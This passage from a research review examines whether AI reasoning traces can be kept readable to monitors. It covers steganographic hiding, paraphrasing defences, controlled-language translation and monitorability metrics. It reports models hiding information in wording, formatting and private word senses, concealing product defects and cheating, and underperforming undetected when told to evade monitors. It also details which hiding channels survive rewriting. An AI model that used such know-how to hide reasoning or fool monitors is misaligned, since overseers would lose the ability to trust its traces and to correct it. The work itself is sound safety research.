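Experiments also suggest that the number of arbitrary choices a task leaves open matters more than the size of the vocabulary. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) tested whether models could work through a hidden problem inside an answer to a different, visible one. On most visible tasks, this was much harder to learn than hiding a message supplied in the prompt. After 760 steps of reinforcement learning, a 35-billion-parameter model with its full vocabulary recorded only 69% of the hidden steps correctly,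 when guessing would give 50%. With the same vocabulary, it reached 100% within about twenty training steps on a visible task that left many arbitrary choices open.

The easier task was also more repetitive, so freedom of choice may not explain the whole difference. The training also rewarded each hidden step, which ordinary training wouldn't do. When Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the 35-billion-parameter model failed even on the easier task, but a model about eleven times larger succeeded.

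### Paraphrasing as a defence

If the hidden information is in the wording, another model can remove it by rewording the text. Roger and Greenblatt studied this defence in 2023, when models could barely hide reasoning, and first showed that models could be trained to do so. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to infer a user's politics from indirect clues and give opinions that matched. It succeeded 54% of the time when answering directly and 80% after learning to hide the intermediate step in its wording.

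To test paraphrasing as a defence, the researchers wrote programs that hid random messages in a model's answers, since models were not good enough at this themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo then paraphrased each answer, and a decoder that knew the hiding scheme tried to recover the message. The paraphraser was usually weaker than the model that wrote the answer, because a strong one might detect the hidden message and preserve it. A judge compared the quality of the answers before and after paraphrasing.

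They estimated the capacity that survived, in bits per answer, as:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

n is the length of the message in bits, and f is the share of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly. The formula treats every other message as completely scrambled. If the decoder recovers every message perfectly, C equals n. If it recovers a 30-bit message perfectly 5% of the time, C is about 1.2 bits.

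Several schemes hid multiple bits per answer without noticeably lowering the answer's quality. Paraphrasing almost always cut this to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly a thousand characters). At that rate, a 100-kilobyte trace could still carry 300 bits, enough to encode 30 words from the Go-Speech list. Roger and Greenblatt therefore proposed paraphrasing a long trace at several points, so that the model could not build on results hidden earlier in the trace.

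The bound applies to the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt built, on short answers to two sets of questions, and it assumes that developers penalise answers that look abnormal. Their programs could do things that a language model would find difficult, which makes the bound conservative, but a future model might also find schemes that no person has thought of. Paraphrasing reduced quality only slightly on mathematics and by about 8% on general requests. Roger and Greenblatt expected paraphrasing to work less well when the paraphraser cannot tell which choices matter, such as the order of two calls in a program.

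Roger later applied the idea to a real reasoning model at Anthropic. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), he had a Claude model paraphrase 10,000 correct mathematics traces from another Claude model, an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The instructions included rules for standardising the text, so the paraphrases were full of stock phrases such as "Doing substitution". He then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had very similar accuracy on the MATH problems.

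This experiment comes closest to testing controlled language in a large model's reasoning, and its accuracy results are encouraging. It also suggests that Claude was not relying on information hidden in its wording, at least on these problems. That conclusion holds only if the paraphraser removed any such information, and later work casts doubt on whether it did.

### Hidden information as a difference between readers

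Under the traditional definition of steganography, a hiding scheme is secure if nobody can statistically distinguish text containing a hidden message from ordinary text. This definition doesn't suit reasoning traces, because a developer would need a sample of traces known to contain nothing hidden, and would have to detect hidden content to collect one. Strange wording isn't a reliable sign of hidden content either, since training can produce it by accident.

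Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, define steganography by its effect on what readers can do. They start with how much a trace helps a reader:

usable information = best score with the trace − best score without it

They calculate this for the model that wrote the trace and for a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any private code. The steganographic gap is the difference:

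gap = usable information for the writer − usable information for the trusted reader

Suppose both models answer 60% of questions correctly without the trace. With it, the writer answers 90% correctly and the trusted reader 70%. The trace raises the writer's accuracy by 30 points and the reader's by 10, so the gap is 20 points, and the reader can't use two-thirds of the useful information.

The researchers tried this on coin-flip models that had learned in training to replace the usual words for the two sides. An ordinary reader missed 92% of what one model gained from its own trace, while a reader that had learned some of the same replacements missed 29%. The gap also shrank when the reader had more tokens to study the trace, because it then more often worked out what the replacements meant.

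Under the definition, unusual wording isn't steganography if others can follow it. In another test, a model used the tone of its summaries of loan applications to signal its decisions. An untrained model interpreted the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap. For the same reason, a harmless paraphrase in controlled English wouldn't count as steganography, but using a word from the permitted list with a private meaning would.

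A developer could therefore measure the gap with and without a language restriction to see whether the restriction helps. But the gap depends on the task used to score the readers. When Anwar and colleagues disguised the words of some traces but left the numbers readable, the gap was near zero for predicting the answers to arithmetic problems but large for detecting remarks by the model that it thought it was being tested. A controlled language could likewise make a model's calculations clear while leaving its motives obscure.

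The test can give misleading results in other ways. A weak reader may miss information that nobody hid, so a developer should try several readers. A model that knows about the test could deliberately do badly when it reads its own trace, which would make the gap look smaller. The test also does not detect information that the model will use only later.

### What a rewriter misses and what it damages

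Anwar and colleagues also tested how well paraphrasing removes information they planted. They trained models to summarise invented loan applications and then decide on each application from its summary alone. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries conveyed without naming. Without that information, a model could be right only about 70% of the time.

One rewriter followed instructions adapted from Roger's. A more thorough one was told to change formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table shows how often the trained models still made the correct decision.

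| Where the information was | Original summary | Mild rewrite | Thorough rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording and grammar | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Content | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The mild rewriter fully removed the information in only one of the six cases, so a developer who found that paraphrasing did not change a model's accuracy could not conclude that nothing was hidden. Neither rewriter had much effect on information in the content, such as the facts a summary emphasised. A rewriter that preserves meaning has to preserve that information, as would a translator into controlled English. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that information can also be carried by the pattern of reasoning steps and survive ordinary paraphrasing, although a rewriter told what to look for removes much of it.

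The thorough rewriter also changed facts. A model that compared originals with rewrites judged that the rewriter had damaged the content of 16% of summaries, ranging from 12% to 24% depending on the type of summary. The rewriter changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly ones, "12 years" to "a decade and a half", and exact sums to vague descriptions. On summaries with nothing hidden in them, a separate model's accuracy on bad applications fell from 67% to 59% because the rewriter had blurred the figures that counted against the applicants.

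A better approach may be to train the rewriter to explain what it reads. On the coin-flip task, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small rewriter for closing the steganographic gap and penalised it when the original model's answer changed. The penalty discouraged it from deleting the hidden information, which would have been the easiest way to close the gap. The rewriter learned to make the information readable to the trusted model and nearly eliminated the gap. The task has only two possible answers, so this result doesn't show that a rewriter could do the same for a long trace about computer code.

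### Translating each step into controlled language

A developer could combine paraphrasing with a controlled language by having a second model translate the reasoning while it is under way:

1. The reasoning model writes one step in ordinary English.
2. A weaker, trusted model translates the step, using one word for each meaning and a fixed set of sentence patterns.
3. Software checks the translation against the word list and the grammar.
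4. The software deletes the original step, and the reasoning model continues from the translation.
5. The monitor reads both versions, in case the translation has smoothed over something odd.

The software would also have to delete the activations that the reasoning model stored while writing the original step. Otherwise the model could keep using them.

This design constrains the reasoning, unlike translating a finished trace, because the model can later use only the information that the translation preserves. The model only has to understand the translation, not write in the controlled language, so it gets no practice at avoiding words.

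The translator would remove most information carried by synonyms, punctuation, layout and sentence structure. It would also make private meanings harder to use. Suppose a model writes "fudge" when it means sabotage. If the translator understands the word and writes "damage on purpose", the monitor can see the plan. If the translator rewrites it as a kind of sweet, the model may lose track of its plan. But if the translator copies the word unchanged, the private meaning survives. The translator should therefore have to flag any word it can't confidently translate.

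The translator has to copy numbers, names and code exactly, so the design wouldn't remove information hidden in them. It also wouldn't remove information hidden in the choice of steps, or affect what the model works out within a single step before translation. Shorter steps would leave less room for this but require more translations, and the reasoning model would have to wait for each one.

Translation errors are the main drawback. Roger's examples include some errors that a controlled language would probably make more common. In one, Claude correctly calculated an answer of −2, then decided to double-check it. The paraphraser replaced this expression of doubt with the stock phrase "This is wrong", which was false. It also wrote that an exact value was "about" one half. In another, the paraphraser didn't fill in the blank in a stock phrase and wrote "This doesn't help with X".

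Rewriting a reasoning trace may make a model less accurate by removing its expressions of doubt. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open reasoning models at various points, had another model change the trace, and let them continue. The models usually recovered, even from false statements, and larger models did so more reliably. But when the other model paraphrased everything written so far, the reasoning models used fewer expressions such as "wait", wrote shorter traces and got fewer answers right. They had apparently adopted the paraphrase's confident style and stopped checking their work. A controlled language for reasoning would therefore need approved ways to express doubt, and the translator would need to distinguish doubt from statements that something is wrong.

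Von Recum and colleagues made one change per trace, on problems that all the models had already solved. Translating every step of a hard problem would give errors many more chances to build up. If each passage had a 16% chance of damage, as the loan summaries did, and the errors were independent, ten passages would have an 83% chance of containing at least one error. A good translator working on short steps should have a lower error rate per step, but it would also have many more than ten steps to translate.

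The reasoning model may not detect changes to its words. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), researchers altered the first half of a trace and asked the model to report any suspected changes as it continued. Models generally did little better than chance. A model can still find a mistake by checking the reasoning, as von Recum's results show, but it will probably treat a plausible mistranslation as its own earlier thought.

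No one appears to have tested the full design. The closest attempt is exploratory: Roger mentions in a footnote that he considered paraphrasing each paragraph before the model continued. Just asking Claude to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered accuracy on MATH by 7%. Training the model in the new format might recover that loss. A test of the design should include a version with the same interruptions but no translation, to show how much of any loss comes from the controlled language.

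### Training with a weaker partner

Tandem training, in which a weaker model takes over at random points, is meant to keep reasoning understandable without a translator. In the experiment by West and colleagues, the stronger model's accuracy on school mathematics had fallen from 39% to 33% by the time it stopped using its private notation, still well above the weaker model's 24%. Much of the loss seems to have come from the training itself rather than from the partner, because accuracy also fell, from 40% to 34%, when the model trained alone and kept using the notation in 99% of its solutions.

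A follow-up avoided most of this loss. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics alongside an untrained copy of the same model. For each word, the software picked one of the two models at random, with equal probability, to write it. The table gives the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

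| Test | Ordinary training | Tandem training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 55.6% | 54.9% |
| Taking turns with the partner, step by step | 52.4% | 54.7% |
| Share of solo score kept | 94.3% | 99.8% |

The tandem-trained model performed about as well alone as the ordinarily trained one, and almost as well when its partner wrote every other step. Its wording also changed less during training, and its next word was easier for the partner to predict. Ordinary training made the model use more headings, bold labels and other formatting, while tandem training made it use more phrases that connect one step to the next, which should also help a person reading the trace.

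Jiao and colleagues also tried penalising the model directly for departing from its partner's word choices. A weak penalty had almost no effect, and a strong one lowered solo performance by more than five points. This is some evidence that, at least for one small model, rewarding reasoning that another model can use lowers performance less than controlling the wording does.

Successful turn-taking doesn't prove that the partner understood the reasoning. Jiao and colleagues point out that the partner may have worked out part of the answer independently, or the stronger model may have corrected the partner's mistakes. The method also lets the stronger model choose among equally clear wordings, and a partner can continue from a sentence that contains a hidden message as long as its ordinary meaning is clear. The stronger model wasn't given anything to hide in either experiment.

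Tandem training might still be a good way to teach a controlled language. In some of West and colleagues' experiments, the stronger model worked in English and its partner in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The stronger model switched to its partner's language within 50 training updates for three of the languages and within 80 for the fourth, without being rewarded for it. It also remained more accurate than its partner. A partner that wrote only in controlled English might lead a reasoning model to switch in the same way. The developer would first have to train a partner that could solve at least some of the problems in controlled English, and nobody seems to have tried this yet.

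## Whether readable reasoning helps a monitor

A model that learned controlled English from such a partner would write its traces in common words and regular sentences. This would help a monitor catch more misbehaviour only if the monitor now misses things because the language is difficult. That doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for most models that researchers have studied. Their traces are already easy to read, and monitors more often fail because a model left something out or used an ordinary word in an unusual sense.

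### Grades for legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, have a language model score each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and from 0 to 4 on coverage. The grader's prompt explains the purpose of the test, defines every score and gives worked examples. The examples all answer the same question, about the length of the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

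| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and works through the sum | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the complete reasoning in German, though the question was in English | 0 | 4 |
| Gives only the last step, the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Describes the numbers as the shapes of clouds above a lake | 2 | 2 |

Simple wording can't make up for a missing step. The trace with only the last step is as plain as any controlled language could make it, but it loses half the marks for coverage because it doesn't show where 25 came from.

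The grader receives only correct answers to hard problems. Easy problems are excluded because a model may already have the answer before it starts and write the trace as a justification. Wrong answers are excluded because they often come with confused traces, which would make a weak model appear to be hiding its reasoning. The prompt also tells the grader to ignore wrong turns and contradictions, as long as the necessary reasoning is somewhere in the trace.

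To check the grader, the researchers damaged good traces, for instance by replacing words with nonsensical ones or deleting paragraphs, and the scores fell as they should. They then graded five models from 2025. Average scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and from 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage. Traces usually lost legibility marks for repetition or a convoluted structure, not for difficult words. A controlled language could hardly improve these scores, and it could lower coverage if a model skipped steps that were awkward to express.

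High scores don't show that a monitor would catch a model trying to evade it, or that the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning. Emmons and colleagues leave both questions to other tests. A trace that used "fix" to mean sabotage would probably get full marks for legibility, because a reader could follow it without realising they had misunderstood it. The researchers advise developers not to train models on these scores, since models might learn to score highly without becoming easier to monitor.

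The test assumes that a model has to reveal its reasoning on tasks it can't do without a trace. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) weakens that assumption by reporting cases in which the model needed its trace to reach the answer but the monitor still couldn't identify a key factor behind it.

### How much a weaker model can use

Another way to measure legibility is to see what a weaker reader can do with a trace. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, cut traces off at many points and had small models finish the problems. A trace's transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy across all the cut-off points:

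transfer utility = average of (accuracy after reading the first x% of the trace)

Suppose a small model gets 20% of problems right after reading a quarter of each trace, 40% after half, 70% after three-quarters and 90% at the end. Its average accuracy across those four points is 55%. With a second set of traces, its accuracy stays at 20% until it reads the final quarter and then jumps to 90%, so the average is only 37.5%. The final accuracy is the same, but the first set of traces explains more before the end.

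The researchers applied this measure to 84,396 traces from 12 open models. The problems came from competition mathematics, GPQA and the logic section of the LSAT, an admissions test for American law schools. Accuracy and transfer utility were only loosely related. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, with 81% of its answers correct, but ranked eleventh for transfer utility, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility. Longer traces were generally more useful to the small models, but length explained only part of the ranking.

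Roytburg and colleagues then asked weak monitors to judge whether traces were correct. On mathematics problems where the researchers had planted errors, a model's transfer utility correlated at 0.90 with the monitor's precision, the share of flagged traces that really were wrong. The correlation was still 0.84 after they adjusted for length. On the LSAT problems, more useful traces led to fewer false alarms, but the monitor found no more of the errors. On GPQA, the apparent benefit disappeared after they adjusted for length, which the researchers attribute to the monitors' lack of scientific knowledge. A monitor that doesn't know chemistry can't tell whether a statement about it is true, even if the trace uses simple words.

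Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. The monitor's F1 score on GPT-OSS-120B's traces was 0.83 for planted errors but 0.47 for the model's own mistakes. The monitor scored higher, 0.63, on the mistakes of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller and less accurate model.

This is fairly good evidence that clearer reasoning helps a weak monitor check mathematics, but it comes from only 12 models, none of which was hiding anything. The study also didn't measure vocabulary. Models score higher on transfer utility when they write out the steps a weaker reader needs, so a controlled language would help most if it led models to write out more steps. Requiring definitions might do that, but penalising length would probably lead models to write out fewer.

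### Steps that look important and steps that are

Even when a monitor understands every sentence, it may not be able to tell which ones led to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by stopping the trace before and after it and letting the model continue 50 times from each point:

importance = P(original answer, with the step) − P(original answer, without it)

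In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake, and the two sentences look almost equally important. After the first, it went over the setup of the problem, which made no difference to the answer. After the second, it went over the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, which raised the share of continuations that end in its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

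In the main test, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. The readers were language models, and they were bad at finding these steps. The best untrained reader scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Training helped, mainly with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained readers ranked highest, 55–60% were important when the answer was wrong, but only 8–16% when it was right. Wrong answers may have been easier because the model often settled on them in its last step, where a reader can guess that something important happened.

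Simpler vocabulary would not have helped with the geometry trace, because both sentences were already in plain English. But the model that wrote the traces in the main test had only 1.7 billion parameters and was not in its thinking mode, so the figures may not apply to leading models. Monitors also don't always need to identify which step caused an answer. If an agent writes that it will cheat, a monitor should flag the sentence even if the agent would have cheated without writing it.

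A trace can also be readable when none of its steps affects the answer. Du and colleagues gave the same small model, now in its thinking mode, 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. The share of traces with at least one important step was 58% without the cue and only 15% with it. The model had usually settled on an answer before it wrote anything, so the trace could contribute little to it.

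### Ordinary words with new meanings

OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, is the best-known example of a model whose traces became hard to read. Some passages repeat words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" for no obvious reason, and others use familiar words with new meanings. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's reinforcement learning. The model rarely used them at first, but later used them more often, and increasingly to mean whatever might be checking or grading its work. It also used "Redwood", the name of a safety research organisation, more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment.

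The strings of repeated words are obvious, but the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot words like "watchers". A word list could remove "overshadows" and still permit "scoreboard". Restricting the senses in which words can be used suits the problem better, because a checker could notice that a task about altering log files doesn't involve a scoreboard.

Researchers disagree about whether o3's strange vocabulary helps the model. Sceptics point out that repeating a word several times would be an inefficient way to encode information, and that other capable models write much more ordinary English. They suspect a flaw in o3's training. Others think that odd text may still help the model reach an answer, and that the meanings of words will drift whenever training rewards only results. Both sides mostly agree that the long repetitions are probably useless. The dispute matters less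 for the word "watchers", since OpenAI's analysis shows that the model used it to refer to something.

Defining the words that o3 uses in new ways would not make its reasoning clear. In the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, one of its authors wrote that the traces were often "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model acted as it did. The author attributed this to the traces' length and disorder as well as their vocabulary.

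### Gibberish from a faulty host

Unreadable text doesn't always come from the model's training. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) reported that several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often wrote traces that made little sense. Jose ran R1 through a company called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with a different company, using the same 100 science questions and the same GPT-4o grading.

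| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. R1 was clearer and more accurate with the new host, so the original host had probably set it up badly. Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose added that gibberish might still help a model somewhat, even if clear reasoning would help it more.

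More recent models give developers better reason to worry about readability. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret, with more jargon. A controlled language might help, since its definitions and limits on word senses are meant to deal with jargon. It is hard to compare companies on readability, though, because the accidental grading that Redwood Research reviewed may have made the traces of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models tidier than they would otherwise be.

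### Measuring detection directly

A developer can test whether a restriction helps monitors by measuring detection instead of readability. OpenAI has built three kinds of evaluations to measure detection, 13 in total.

| Evaluation | What the researchers know | What the monitor must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They changed something, such as adding a hint, and the model's behaviour changed | Whether the change influenced the model |
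| Process | Experts have listed the ways to solve the problem | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | They can check the output for a property, such as cheating | Whether the output has that property |

Researchers running an intervention evaluation have to compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. *Learning to Be Monitored* counts an outcome as caused by the intervention only if it would not have happened otherwise, so a hint that the model considers and rejects does not count.

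*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the main score as a product:

score = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but no specificity, so it scores zero. A restricted language could therefore raise the score by reducing false alarms, even if the monitor caught no more cases.

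OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when models reasoned for longer. A small model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing. This is mildly encouraging for controlled English, which tends to be longer than free English, but only if the extra text contains more of the reasoning. Replacing one technical term with ten words may add length without giving the monitor any new information.

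More capable monitors also did better on the same traces, as did monitors that spent more effort reasoning, so the weaker monitors missed information that was already in the text. Clearer language might help them find it, but a developer could instead use a better monitor without changing the reasoning model.

Results were very poor on Scruples, a set of moral dilemmas that OpenAI used to test for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Du and colleagues' result on dilemmas from the same collection suggests a reason. If the prompt has already settled the answer, the model may have little need to write about the influence.

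Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything suspicious, improved detection further. The trace the model wrote while answering was more useful to the monitor than the answer itself. Nobody seems to have tried a controlled language in these follow-ups, but the risk would be low because the model could still do its original work in free English. The developer could ask for definitions and short sentences only in the follow-up.

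In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in the two large training runs it examined. In September 2026, it reported that monitorability had dropped for GPT-6 Astra at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its traces, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI attributes none of this to strange vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes preparing for the possibility that developers will no longer be able to monitor traces at all.

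### Rewarding what a monitor can learn

Training can address missing information more directly. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards a model for traces that reveal more about its output and penalises changes in the output that a given trace leads to. Anwar and colleagues tested it on the coding model that had learned to hide its cheating and on models whose traces had become less informative for other reasons.

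In one experiment, they first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. They scored the traces with Emmons and colleagues' two grades, combined as follows:

monitorability score = √(legibility × coverage)

On GPQA, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training for monitorability then recovered 56% of the loss, raising the score to about 3.66, and the model kept 80% of the reduction in length. Although it trained only on GPQA questions, the model also recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 24% on AIME. The original losses were also small, so the recovery on AIME was less than a tenth of a point.

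Another experiment used a customer-support model that had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects and obscure its reasoning about them. Before the new training, the model denied a defect in 56% of the conversations where there was one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. Afterwards, it denied a defect in 24.5% of them, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials. The test conversations were new but of the same kind as those in training.

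The researchers also tried the method on a seven-billion-parameter model that they had not deliberately made harder to monitor. Monitors read part of a trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. The table gives the monitors' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on safe responses and their accuracy on unsafe ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test of harmful requests | GPT-4.1-nano as monitor | Qwen3.5-35B as monitor |
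|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% |

Both monitors improved on all three tests, although neither was used in the training. The gains are useful, but the monitors still make many errors. The researchers trained a separate model for each test and evaluated it on new questions from the same test, so the results don't show whether training on one kind of harmful request helps with another.

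Anwar and colleagues also used Du's measure to check whether the reasoning had more influence on the answers. Among the shortened GPQA traces, the share with at least one important passage rose from 37% to about 42%, a difference within the margin of error. On Scruples, the traces roughly doubled in length, so the method can take much more compute.

A vocabulary restriction makes the form of a trace predictable but doesn't require the trace to be informative. "I will use the quick fix" satisfies the Go-Speech word list whether the agent repairs the bug or hides it. Under Anwar and colleagues' reward, the agent would earn little for that sentence if it wrote it equally often before honest and dishonest code, because the sentence wouldn't help anyone predict which was coming. The agent would earn more by describing what it was about to do.

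The reward may also carry less risk than fine-tuning on rules about form of teaching a model to control its traces. After accounting for trace length, the researchers found no meaningful rise in controllability on GPQA, whereas such fine-tuning has made models better at avoiding certain words.

A sense restriction might address a weakness in the reward. The reward's penalty compares the model with an earlier version of itself, so it discourages new private meanings but not those the earlier version already had. If a model like o3 already used "watchers" to mean its graders, it could keep doing so without penalty. A developer could combine the two methods by requiring definitions for unusual senses and rewarding traces for what they reveal. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a model might learn to write false definitions that help predict its output.

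### People and models as readers

Difficult words rarely cause a capable automated monitor to fail. It is more likely to fail because the model left out its plan, the monitor can't check a specialised claim, or a familiar word has a new meaning. Only the last is a language problem, and fixing it requires controlling what each word means rather than shortening the list of allowed words.

Small monitors are a partial exception. Developers may prefer them because they are cheap to run, or because they trust an older and weaker model not to cooperate with the one it is checking. Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that small monitors benefit when traces spell out more steps, at least in mathematics. It is unknown whether simpler words would help them, because no one has varied the vocabulary while keeping the steps the same.

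People have more to gain than automated monitors do. In the trials with mechanics and students, controlled English sometimes helped readers with difficult documents, and a dense trace full of jargon is difficult to read. People read few traces, but these are often the most important ones, such as those an automated monitor has flagged. They also find things that no monitor was told to look for, as OpenAI's researchers did when they noticed "watchers".

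For these readers, a developer could have a model translate only the flagged passages into controlled English and show the translations beside the originals. The translator would again have to mark any word it was unsure of, because translating "watchers" as "people who look" without comment would hide what the reviewer needed to see.
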